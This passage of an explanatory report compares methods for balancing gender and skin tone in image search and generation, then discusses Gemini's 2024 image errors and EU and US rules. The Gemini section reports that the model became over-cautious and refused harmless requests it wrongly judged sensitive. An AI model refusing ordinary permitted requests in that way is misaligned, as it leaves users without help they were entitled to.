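| CLIP, unmodified | 0.357 | 46.2% | 0.500 | 46.2% |
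| Embedding edit (mutual information) | 0.254 | 42.2% | 0.410 | 42.3% |
| Embedding edit (adversarial training) | 0.260 | 37.8% | 0.488 | 43.3% |
| Correction for label error | 0.262 | 44.2% | 0.279 | 34.7% |
| Pairs, labels predicted by CLIP | 0.044 | 42.5% | 0.257 | 36.0% |
| Pairs, labels from a trained classifier | 0.117 | 42.1% | 0.096 | 37.9% |
| Pairs, labels from people | 0 | 42.4% | 0 | 41.3% |

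Skin tone is a problem for predicted labels as well as for control sets. CLIP's predicted labels nearly close the gender gap but leave about half of the skin-tone gap. Prediction errors also reduce recall more for skin tone than for gender. Balancing skin tone lowers recall by about 5 percentage points with human labels and by 8 to 10 with predicted labels.

One advantage of the gap over the anti-stereotypical share is that it measures each results page separately and ignores which gender is ahead, so a method can't score well by filling the results for "nurse" with men, as QS-balanced did. However, a method can lower its gap by showing fewer people, because pictures with no gender label count towards the 100 results but not towards the difference. A page with 10 men and 90 pictures of empty offices would score 0.1. Kong and colleagues reason that viewers can't perceive a gender in such pictures,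 but people gave no gender label to 39% of this collection, and the gap alone doesn't show how much of a method's lower score comes from showing fewer people.

Balancing reduces accuracy most at the top of the list. Kong and colleagues searched Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, by caption and checked whether the matching picture came back. With balancing, it was among the first ten results 92.6% of the time, against 93.6% without, but it came first only 41.2% of the time, against 67.2%. When the number of places is odd, the method fills the last one from a randomly chosen gender, so with a single place it chooses between a man and a woman at random.

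Mehrotra and Celis allow for wrong labels by using the probability that each label is right, so ten pictures with a 0.6 probability of showing a woman count as six women. When Kong and colleagues adapted this algorithm to CLIP, it left a gender gap of 0.262, six times that of simple pairing. They attribute this to the classifier's probabilities, which were unreliable on pictures unlike its training data, and to the algorithm's assumption that the pictures are independent. The correction depends on accurate error estimates, which are hard to obtain for a new collection.

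All these methods assign a group to every picture and usually store the label. This is their main drawback compared with control sets, which keep no such record. Like quotas on known labels, they also run out of suitable pictures when a group is scarce, as with women in the CelebA search for "mustache".

### Why removing gender from embeddings is not enough

Other methods change the embeddings so that gender or race no longer affects the ranking. In CLIP, the text embedding of "nurse" is unusually close to "female" and that of "doctor" to "male", so a search for either word favours images of one gender, even among pictures that are otherwise equally relevant.

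Early methods either trained the network against a second model that predicted gender from the network's embeddings (adversarial training) or removed the numbers in each embedding most closely associated with gender (the mutual-information edit). Kong and colleagues explain why neither can produce a gender-balanced page when the collection is unbalanced. If gender has no influence on the scores, the top results are a random draw with respect to gender, so a collection with 70% men gives a page with about 70% men. On the 45 occupations from Kay's study, the mutual-information edit removed most of the link between gender and similarity, but the gaps for most occupations clustered around 0.4, the gap in the whole collection.

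This limit applies to the newer methods too. Papers on them often use the collection's mix as the measure of success, and an edit of this kind can't be expected to do better than that. A control set can be used to aim beyond that mix, because its make-up sets the target and can differ from the collection's.

### Subspace removal

Newer work mostly leaves the network as it is and edits the embeddings it produces. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) argues that gender isn't stored in a few of an embedding's numbers but spread across many, along certain directions. Its method finds and removes those directions:

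1. Train a simple linear classifier to predict gender from labelled embeddings.
2. Remove from every embedding the direction that the classifier relied on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat, typically until five directions are gone.
4. Add back the same neutral value to every embedding along the removed directions, estimated from pictures whose gender a classifier was unsure of.

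Suppose an embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and its first number encodes gender. Removing the gender information gives (0, 0.8), while replacing it with a neutral value of 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.8). After replacement, every picture has 0.1 in that position, so the number no longer separates women from men. The neutral value keeps the embeddings close to those the network normally produces.

To check the removal, the study trained new linear classifiers on the edited embeddings of FairFace portraits. Each column of the table shows how accurately the classifiers recovered an attribute after the method had removed it.

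| Embeddings | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 100 of 512 numbers replaced (an earlier method, SFID) | 94.0% | 70.9% | 59.6% |
| 5 directions removed | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 directions removed | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Replacing individual numbers hardly helped. Removing directions worked much better, but the attributes overlap. Removing ten race directions lowered the accuracy for gender from 94.7% to 68.3%, and for age from 60.2% to 47.5%. Balancing only race this way would therefore distort other information about people. The test also covers only linear classifiers, and a more complex classifier might recover more of the removed information.

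In caption searches on Flickr30K, removing five directions reduced the Skew of one version of CLIP from 0.172 to 0.070 without lowering recall. For another network, XVLM, Skew fell only from 0.236 to 0.186, and the share of searches that returned the right picture first fell from 80.8% to 79.1%. The classifiers in step 1 need pictures labelled with gender or race, but these pictures don't have to come from the collection being searched.

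### A closed-form solution

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) uses no labelled pictures. For a query such as "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes male and female versions of the phrase, with variants such as "a masculine doctor". The method averages the text embeddings for each gender and subtracts one average from the other to get the gender direction. This cancels most of what the two averages share, here the meaning "doctor". Older projection methods removed the male and female phrases themselves and so lost some of that meaning.

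The method then decides how much of the gender direction to remove, without any tuning. An embedding e of length 1 has a part of length p along the gender direction and a part of length q at right angles to it, with p² + q² = 1. Removing the gender part completely leaves an embedding whose similarity to the original is q. Removing nothing leaves the whole of p. The formula picks the point between them at which both costs are the same fraction of their worst case:

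remaining gender part / p = loss of similarity to the original / (1 − q)

Suppose p = 0.6 and q = 0.8. The solution keeps a gender part of 0.24, or 40% of the original. The edited embedding has a similarity of 0.92 to the original, a loss of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for complete removal. The method therefore leaves some gender information in place by design. This is a reasonable default when the embedding's use is unknown, but developers of a search engine with a strict target would want to remove more.

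On Flickr30K, the method reduced MaxSkew for gender from 0.203 to 0.118, which leaves the over-represented gender with about 1.13 times its share of the collection. The right picture still appeared among the first five results 90.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% before. An older edit that needs labelled pictures reduced MaxSkew to 0.117, but the right picture appeared in the first five only 87.7% of the time. On another collection, COCO, MaxSkew for gender and skin tone together fell from 0.134 to 0.101. Editing only the text or only the pictures worked less well than editing both. Because the directions depend on the query, a search engine would have to run a language model for each new query and adjust the candidate pictures to match, repeated work that a fixed control set doesn't require.

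### Neuron-level edits

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) looks for representations of gender and race inside the network that people can inspect. Its method, DebiasLens, uses a sparse autoencoder. This small extra network turns each embedding into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from the list. Each position in the list is called a neuron. The researchers trained the autoencoder without labels, then used labelled faces to find neurons that were active for at least 90% of one group's pictures but fewer than 90% of every other group's. To edit an embedding, they set the strongest of these neurons to zero, rebuilt the embedding, and blended 60% of the result with 40% of the original.

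On the gender-balanced FairFace portraits, the text version of DebiasLens reduced MaxSkew for occupation queries from 0.335 to 0.162, which means the majority gender fell from about 70% to 59% of the top 1,000 results. Two competing methods did better on occupations, at 0.145 and 0.102, but DebiasLens did better on queries built around adjectives or stereotypes. Race was harder to balance. At the usual blend, switching off the race neurons in CLIP's image encoder left a MaxSkew of 0.558, compared with 0.610 for randomly chosen neurons, so the most over-represented category still had about 1.75 times its share.

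How much accuracy the edited image encoder loses depends on the blend. On an easy test with ten kinds of object, its accuracy was 97.5% at the 60% blend, compared with 99.5% without the edit. With the rebuilt embedding alone, accuracy fell to 59.1%.

The advantage of neurons is that an engineer can look at the pictures that activate one. These pictures show that neurons, like control images, can mix one trait with another. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on celebrity photographs, one "female" neuron also responded to hairstyle. Ten of the 25 age neurons leaned towards one gender, and switching off age neurons also reduced gender skew.

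The gains reported in these papers may depend on how well the baselines were tuned. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared fairness methods on seven image collections, with carefully tuned ordinary training as the baseline. When accuracy was counted as well as fairness, most of the methods had no significant advantage over the baseline, and randomly altering the training pictures often worked better. The tests cover image classification, not search, and apply most directly to methods that retrain a network. But the choice of baseline matters just as much when a search method appears to beat a rival left on its default settings.

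### Learning what people see as different

Quotas and edits both start from a list of attributes. Google's PATHS (Perception-Aligned Text-derived Human representation Space), by Srinivasan and colleagues, instead uses two training stages to try to learn an embedding in which distance reflects how different two people look to human raters.

The text stage starts from CoCa, a network that, like CLIP, places images and text in one space. The researchers combined 100 nouns for people, such as "bride" and "doctor", with adjectives for the attributes that the 18 experts had named, such as "Buddhist". For each noun, they found the directions in which the phrases differed most, then averaged these directions over the nouns. Because of the shared space, the same directions describe differences between people in images. The researchers also used phrases like "bride at the beach" to find directions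 for the background, which they removed from the resulting 12-number embedding.

In the perception stage, the researchers used the raters' odd-one-out choices to learn a 12 × 12 table of weights that moves pictures closer together when raters see the people in them as alike. One rater each from Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines judged every one of the 30,000 sets, for a total of 120,000 judgments. A control set requires someone to judge only 24 pictures. MMR then selects the results, measuring variety by average distance in the new space.

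The evaluation used Celis and Keswani's occupation pictures and the Diverse People Dataset, which has about 100 pictures for each of 100 real queries from Americans. The researchers added words to some searches, as in "handsome elderly man", to make sure that each query had varied candidates. The table gives the net percentage of pages that raters found more diverse than pages ranked by relevance alone.

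| Space in which MMR measured variety | Occupation pictures | Diverse People Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | +4.2 | +23.8 |
| Skin-tone and gender classifiers | +31.2 | +42.1 |
| CoCa, unmodified | −30.5 | +55.6 |
| Text stage only | +28.2 | +52.2 |
| Perception stage only | +8.4 | +12.0 |
| Both stages (PATHS) | +57.9 | +53.9 |

PATHS is the only method that does well on both. For the query "bride", it moved up a bride in traditional Chinese dress and a bride in a wheelchair. The classifier method moved up a Black bride surrounded by her wedding party, and generally brought more men into the results, because it rewarded a mix of genders for a query about women.

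Several results weaken the case for PATHS. Random reshuffling scored +23.8 on the Diverse People Dataset, so almost any change to the page would produce nearly half of the gain there. The perception stage, which is the expensive part, also looks less useful in direct comparisons, where raters' scores put PATHS pages ahead of text-only pages by just 0.8 points on occupations and 1.3 on the Diverse People Dataset. Even after training, the learned distances ordered all the pictures correctly for only about a third of the test sets. When MMR gave more weight to variety, the text stage alone had the better average over the two collections.

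PATHS can make a page more varied, but it also doesn't let an operator set a target, such as 50% women or the mix in a workforce. A quota can express such a target directly, and a control set can at least approximate it. The raters' judgments determine what counts as variety, and the search queries and most of the experts came from the United States. The scores in the table measure only diversity, not how much relevance each method lost.

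### Must a control set be rebuilt for every collection?

Srinivasan and colleagues object that every new set of images needs its own control set, which would make the method useless to a service that constantly handles new queries. The published experiments only partly support this objection. Control sets made for occupations did poorly on celebrity faces, but a single set of parliamentary portraits worked for all 96 occupation queries.

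A general curated dataset could remove most of the manual work. For example, MOPR automatically draws its reference pictures for each query from FairFace. But FairFace consists of face portraits, and such collections don't transfer perfectly either. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* compared the 100 embedding numbers most useful for predicting gender in FairFace with the 100 most useful in FACET, a collection of people in everyday scenes. The two sets had 40 numbers in common, compared with about 20 expected by chance. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* attributes the weak results of several competing methods on full-body photographs to their reliance on face collections.

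The objection therefore applies more to small, hand-picked sets than to large ones with varied kinds of picture. It also applies to PATHS to some extent, because its 12 directions come from one list of attributes and one group of raters. A service in another region might have to repeat both stages.

### Skin tone at Pinterest and Google

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used predicted labels to diversify a live service. Silva and colleagues published the method, which works on beauty and fashion content, in 2023 as *Representation Online Matters*. Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as using a classifier for each attribute and concentrating on skin tone. The system first makes sure the pool of candidates includes people with different skin tones, since re-ranking can't add anyone the search didn't retrieve. It then ranks the pool, in later versions with a DPP, the same kind of process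 that Celis and colleagues combined with quotas. In live tests on search, product recommendations and new users' home feeds, the range of skin tones grew while measures of use stayed level or improved.

This is better evidence about users than any laboratory test of control sets, none of which involved people doing their own searches. But the result may not carry over to occupations, because people searching for make-up and clothes have a practical reason to want pictures of people who look like them, while someone searching for "plumber" does not.

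When Google released the Monk scale in 2022, it added a filter to Google Images that let users narrow make-up searches by skin tone. It said it was also showing a wider range of skin tones in broad searches about people. Because users choose whether to apply the filter, it avoids the objection that Google is steering results, but it has no effect for people who don't use it.

### Reference pictures for image generators

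An image generator has no collection to choose from, so balancing its results means changing the images it generates. ITI-GEN, from 2023, is the method most similar to a control set. It takes a small set of reference pictures for each category, such as faces labelled female and faces labelled male, and calculates the direction from one group's average embedding to the other's. It then learns extra pieces of prompt whose text embeddings differ in the same direction. Adding each piece to an equal number of prompts should give an even mix. As with matched control images, whatever the two reference sets share cancels out, but if they differ in background or age, the method learns that difference as part of gender.

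FairRAG, from 2024, uses reference photographs while generating images. For each prompt, it searches a database for photographs of people from different groups, and a small added module turns each photograph into an input that guides the generator. This is similar to an image search followed by drawing, so the choice of database limits who can appear. With both methods, someone else must decide which prompts call for variety. Google's Gemini drew criticism in 2024 for getting that decision wrong.

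Editing the text embedding also reduces gender imbalance in image generators, but only modestly. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* applied its edit to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated 100 pictures for each of 34 occupations. The imbalance score fell from 0.479 to 0.397, which means the more common gender's share fell from roughly 84% to 78%. When prompts specified a gender, an older method that removed the whole gender direction drew the wrong one far more often. On the five hardest such prompts, 53.4% of its pictures showed the right gender, compared with 74.6% for the closed-form edit and 75.4% for the unmodified generator.

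Subspace removal gave a similar figure on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The more common gender's share fell from 83.3% to 78.7%, averaged over 83 occupations. That study generated only ten pictures per prompt, so even a generator equally likely to show either gender would score about 62%, because ten random pictures seldom split five and five. The edit removed a little over a fifth of the excess above 62%.

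## When does steering go wrong, and who should decide on it?

Whether a search engine should balance its results depends on the query. For an open query such as "doctor", many people would be correct results, so the engine can choose among them. For a factual query such as "Founding Fathers", the pictures should show the particular historical people the term refers to. For a group query such as "women engineers", the user has named the group, so adding men works against the request.

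Results for factual queries can still need correction. Rohrbach and colleagues found too few women in the US Senate results. Steering those results towards the Senate's actual membership would have made them more accurate, while an equal split would have shown too many women. Some queries are also hard to classify. There is no definitive list of who should appear for "nurse in 1950", but history limits the plausible mix.

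### Why one control set can't suit every query

Celis and Keswani use the same control set for every query. If α also stays the same, the only input to QS-balanced that changes between queries is each image's distance from the query.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and the algorithm has reached a control image of a woman. The candidates for "doctor" include a male doctor, at a distance of 0.2 from the query and 0.9 from the control image, and a female doctor, at 0.5 and 0.3. The man scores 0.55 and the woman 0.40, so the algorithm picks the woman, who has the lower score, as intended. If the candidates for "Founding Fathers" include a portrait of James Madison and a photograph of an actress in eighteenth-century costume, at the same distances as the male and female doctors, the scores are also the same and the algorithm picks the actress. It would pick Madison over her only if her photograph were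 more than 0.8 from the query.

Group queries can fail in the same way. For "women engineers", a female engineer might be at a distance of 0.1 from the query and 0.8 from a male control image, for a score of 0.45. A male engineer at 0.4 and 0.2 would score 0.30 and be shown instead. If this happened for every male control image, half the page would show men.

A wide enough gap in the query distances prevents such errors, as it did in the celebrity search for "mustache". But that search used a trained classifier. For occupations, Celis and Keswani compared images with reference pictures, and that method might not separate Madison from the actress nearly as well.

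A search engine could sort its queries first and set α to 0 for those where balance makes no sense. Celis and Keswani made a similar distinction by hand when they judged their results, though their algorithm ran on all 37 facial attributes without it. They counted an attribute as gender-neutral if people commonly associate it with all genders, balanced results are the goal, and the collection has enough pictures of both women and men. "Smiling" and "eyeglasses" qualified and "mustache" did not. The classification still took judgment, since earlier studies had found a link between gender and smiling in photographs from public occasions.

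### The Gemini images of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. The company paused it three weeks later, after users complained about inaccurate and offensive images, including historical ones. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

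He named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but failed to allow for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan's examples cover all three kinds of query. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want a variety of people. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. By this account, Google made the mistake described in the Madison example by applying a single adjustment too widely. Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, so it is unclear whether Google had altered users' prompts, the model's training or both.

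According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the biased and offensive responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines and more testing before launches.

Raghavan stressed that Gemini is separate from Google Search. The difference matters because an image generator creates new pictures of people, while a search engine retrieves existing ones. Oversteering a search for "Founding Fathers" would return actors or irrelevant portraits, which is a milder error than generating a realistic picture of a Founding Father who never existed. But a viewer who sees only the thumbnail may not notice that the person is an actor.

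### How much accuracy do diversity instructions cost?

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in image generators in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They had the language model GPT-4o list historical events and groups of participants, search Wikipedia for evidence, and label which races or genders were present and which was the most common. This gave 756 test cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

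The researchers asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, to show the faces of representative participants in each event. They then repeated the prompt, adding either a request for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups) or a statement that anyone could be a participant, whatever their race or gender. A face classifier sorted the people in the pictures into seven racial categories and two genders.

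Two of the measures are accuracy on the groups present and surplus groups. Suppose the real participants were all White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people. The picture matches them on five of the seven categories (White is present, and four others are absent), so its accuracy is 71%. It adds two groups out of seven, so its surplus is 29%. The table shows the results for DALL-E 3 on race.

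| Added to the request | Accuracy on the most common group | Accuracy on the groups present | Surplus of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| "Irrespective of race" | 72.2% | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 14.4% |

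The instructions lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy on the groups present by about eight points. It got about three of the seven categories wrong with an instruction and about two and a half without one, so most of the error was already there, though some of it may come from the classifier. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell less, by three to five points.

Wan and colleagues' headline figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, is the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender in DALL-E 3's pictures. The gender figure is so high mainly because the surplus started at only 5%. The gender results also appear to contain a copying mistake, since the row for the "diverse" instruction is identical for both generators on all four measures.

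Looking up the facts first was the remedy that worked best on race. A language model retrieves Wikipedia passages about who took part in the event, works out the racial or gender mix, and adds it to the request. Accuracy on which groups were present then rose above its level with no diversity instruction. The test favours this remedy, because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia through a similar process. It also covers only factual queries, where the looked-up facts in effect cancel the diversity instruction, so it doesn't show whether the same system would still vary its pictures of doctors.

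The choice of target can cause the same kind of error. Jung and colleagues' ENIAC test showed that an even split between men and women can show too few women in a historical group, as well as too many.

### Does steering misstate reality?

Donald Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), makes a blunt version of this objection. It describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as replacing a commitment to truth with preferred outcomes, and its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings.

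The objection is right for factual queries, but it holds for open queries only if unsteered results are accurate, and audits of searches for occupations found that they were not. In 2013, Google's results for chief executives showed a smaller share of women than the workforce did, so steering towards the workforce share would have made them more accurate.

The objection is stronger when results show an even split for a job that few women do, particularly one that viewers know little about. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment, a balanced page made people more likely to guess that a lapidary was a woman. If nearly all lapidaries were men, that page would have misled them. The risk looks smaller for familiar subjects, since the balanced page in Rohrbach and colleagues' experiment did not lead people to overestimate the number of women in parliament.

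A search engine could reduce the risk further by telling users when it has diversified a page, or by showing the workforce figure beside the pictures. Either would let users read the page as a range of possible doctors instead of a sample of real ones.

### Is it a hidden editorial choice?

Someone who searches for "engineer" can't tell from the results page whether an algorithm has adjusted the mix of people shown. A company could therefore promote its own view of how society should look to millions of users who assume the results are neutral.

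One defence of steering is that every ranking involves choices. Engineers decide how much weight to give to relevance, repetition and the ratings of users, who tend to prefer stereotypical pictures. Ranking by relevance alone also favours some groups, so leaving a page unsteered is a decision too. But this doesn't justify steering in secret. A company that thinks it has good reasons to balance its results can publish those reasons, along with the target and the queries it applies to.

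Control sets are easier to explain to users than most methods. A company could publish 24 pictures and one value of α, and users could see roughly what kinds of images the algorithm promotes. An engine could also let users switch the control set off, or leave it off until they ask for it, as Google does with its skin-tone filter.

### Can a balanced page hide exclusion?

A page of image results in which half of the chief executives are women may suggest that women no longer face barriers to the job. Viewers might then care less about discrimination, and a company could improve its pictures without changing whom it hires or promotes.

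The experiments on search results did not measure concern about discrimination, so the size of this effect is unknown. The nearest evidence, Rohrbach and colleagues' work on electability, points the other way, suggesting that a skewed results page can also do harm by hiding the people who already hold the job.

If Google balanced the results for "person" everywhere, researchers could also no longer use them to study the link with national gender inequality that Vlasceanu and Amodio found. This is a reason for search engines to keep an unsteered version for auditors, and to use workforce shares on pages meant to inform people about a job, but it is a weak reason to leave the skew in place for everyone else.

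### Badly chosen and malicious control sets

A control set can increase a skew as easily as reduce it. If someone uses a set of 22 pictures of men and two of women to choose 50 results, the female control images get only four of the 48 places in the first two rounds. Women could still enter through the male control images, but only by fitting the query very well. Celis and Keswani's experiments support this, since the share of women in the results followed the share in the set.

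Subtler choices of control set would be harder to spot. A set of 12 men of all ages and 12 young female models might produce results with equal numbers of men and women, but the women would probably be younger than the men, as they already are in Google's pictures. An auditor who checked only the gender balance would miss this.

Celis and Keswani warn that unrepresentative or adversarially chosen control sets can harm accuracy and fairness more than they help. They want companies to let the public examine the control set and the criteria for choosing it. A control set is much easier to inspect than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers or more. Anyone can look through 24 pictures in a few minutes and notice if all the women are young.

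But looking at the pictures is not enough, because their effect depends on the similarity function. The evenly split parliamentary portraits looked fine but still brought in too few women. A better audit would also run the control set with the query switched off (α = 1) and count who appears. On the occupation pictures, this test would have exposed the problem before any user saw the results. To run it, an auditor needs the similarity function and the collection as well as the control set.

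Publishing the control set would also let a stock-photo company produce pictures that closely resemble the control images and so get more places in the results. Changing the set regularly would limit this, but every new set would need another check.

### Who should choose the set?

Celis and Keswani chose the control sets for their experiments themselves, but they propose that users and affected communities help choose the sets for real services. They compare this to voting and argue that users should decide whether a set is diverse.

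The proposal leaves open whom to ask. Google's users live worldwide, and even trained raters from different countries disagree about skin tone. A simple vote could also entrench stereotypes, since Kay and colleagues found that people rate a page higher when it shows more of the gender that dominates the job. Members of small groups would be outvoted on the pictures that matter most to them. A panel that reserves places for these groups and chooses from a pool engineers have already tested might work better.

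Celis and Keswani also suggest that outsiders could apply a control set without the search company's help. Their algorithms only re-rank results, so a third party could build a browser extension that reorders Google's pictures. The extension would need little computation, with 2,400 distance calculations for 100 results and a control set of 24. It wouldn't have Google's relevance scores, but it could use each picture's position on the page instead.

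The main limit would be the supply of pictures. If Google's results for a job included no dark-skinned women, for example, an extension would have no pictures of them to move up, and unlike QS-balanced in the experiments, it could not use pictures from other occupations. Celis and Keswani add that outsiders see only a fraction of the collection, so they can't easily judge whether a control set suits it. They conclude that the company and its users should both take part. An extension does have the advantage that its users have all chosen to use it.

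Neither idea appears to have gone beyond a proposal. The browser plugin that Keswani and Celis later suggested would measure balance but not change it. Of this work, Srinivasan and colleagues' came closest to participation by involving experts and raters, but they helped build an embedding and did not choose a control set.

### European rules on racial data

EU law on bias correction affects what data a private company may use, and the US order affects what it can sell to the US government. Neither requires or forbids a control set in the company's image search.

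In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of certain sensitive personal data unless an exception applies. The list reproduced with *Article 4a* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. It does not include gender or skin tone, although a regulator could treat a skin-tone label as information about racial origin.

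The AI Act of 2024 gave a legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias, but its Article 10(5) covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) deleted that paragraph and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the change to 27 July 2026.

Article 4a also covers the providers and users of other AI systems, which would include most image search. They may use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. A company would have to argue that skewed pictures of engineers meet this test, which is far from certain because the measured effects on beliefs are small. The article does not require a company that is not a high-risk provider to look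 for bias.

Several further conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the task.
- The company must limit reuse of the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and control and document who has access.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
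- Its records must explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

These conditions have mixed consequences for control sets. Labelling millions of pictures by race is harder to justify when a method exists that needs labels for only 24, though a company could reply that control sets have done little for skin tone so far. Sharing the racial labels along with the pictures for public audits would break the ban on access by others. But QS-balanced doesn't use the labels once the set exists, so the company could delete them and publish only the pictures, or use artificial faces.

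The strict wording was still in question in January 2026, when the EU's data protection bodies urged legislators to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office will have sole power to enforce the act for AI systems built into very large search engines, with some exceptions. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself still had to pass through the legislative process at the start of July 2026, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

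### The US order on "woke AI"

Trump signed the US order on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful, giving priority to historical accuracy, and ideologically neutral. Its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which on a plain reading describes most methods for balancing pictures.

The order's reach is narrower than its language suggests. It covers government purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work. It also defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, which excludes image search engines, even though its leading example concerns pictures. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links that example to Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine, which the order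 does not name.

The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...". Vendors can meet the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A published control set that users can switch off would fit this exception better than hidden tuning like Gemini's.

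On 11 December 2025, the director of the White House budget office told federal agencies to put the order's two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). For image generators, agencies must use the guidance "where practicable" when they decide what documents to demand from vendors. The memo repeats the neutrality principle without the order's reference to DEI, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

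The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed its own contract clause in March 2026 and a narrower version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version also drops the mention of DEI. It would make contractors pay for removing a model only if they fail to fix a violation after written notice. The public had until early August to comment.

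The Pentagon followed with guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo with model contract language and a form on which officials select what a vendor must disclose. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of what it is buying.
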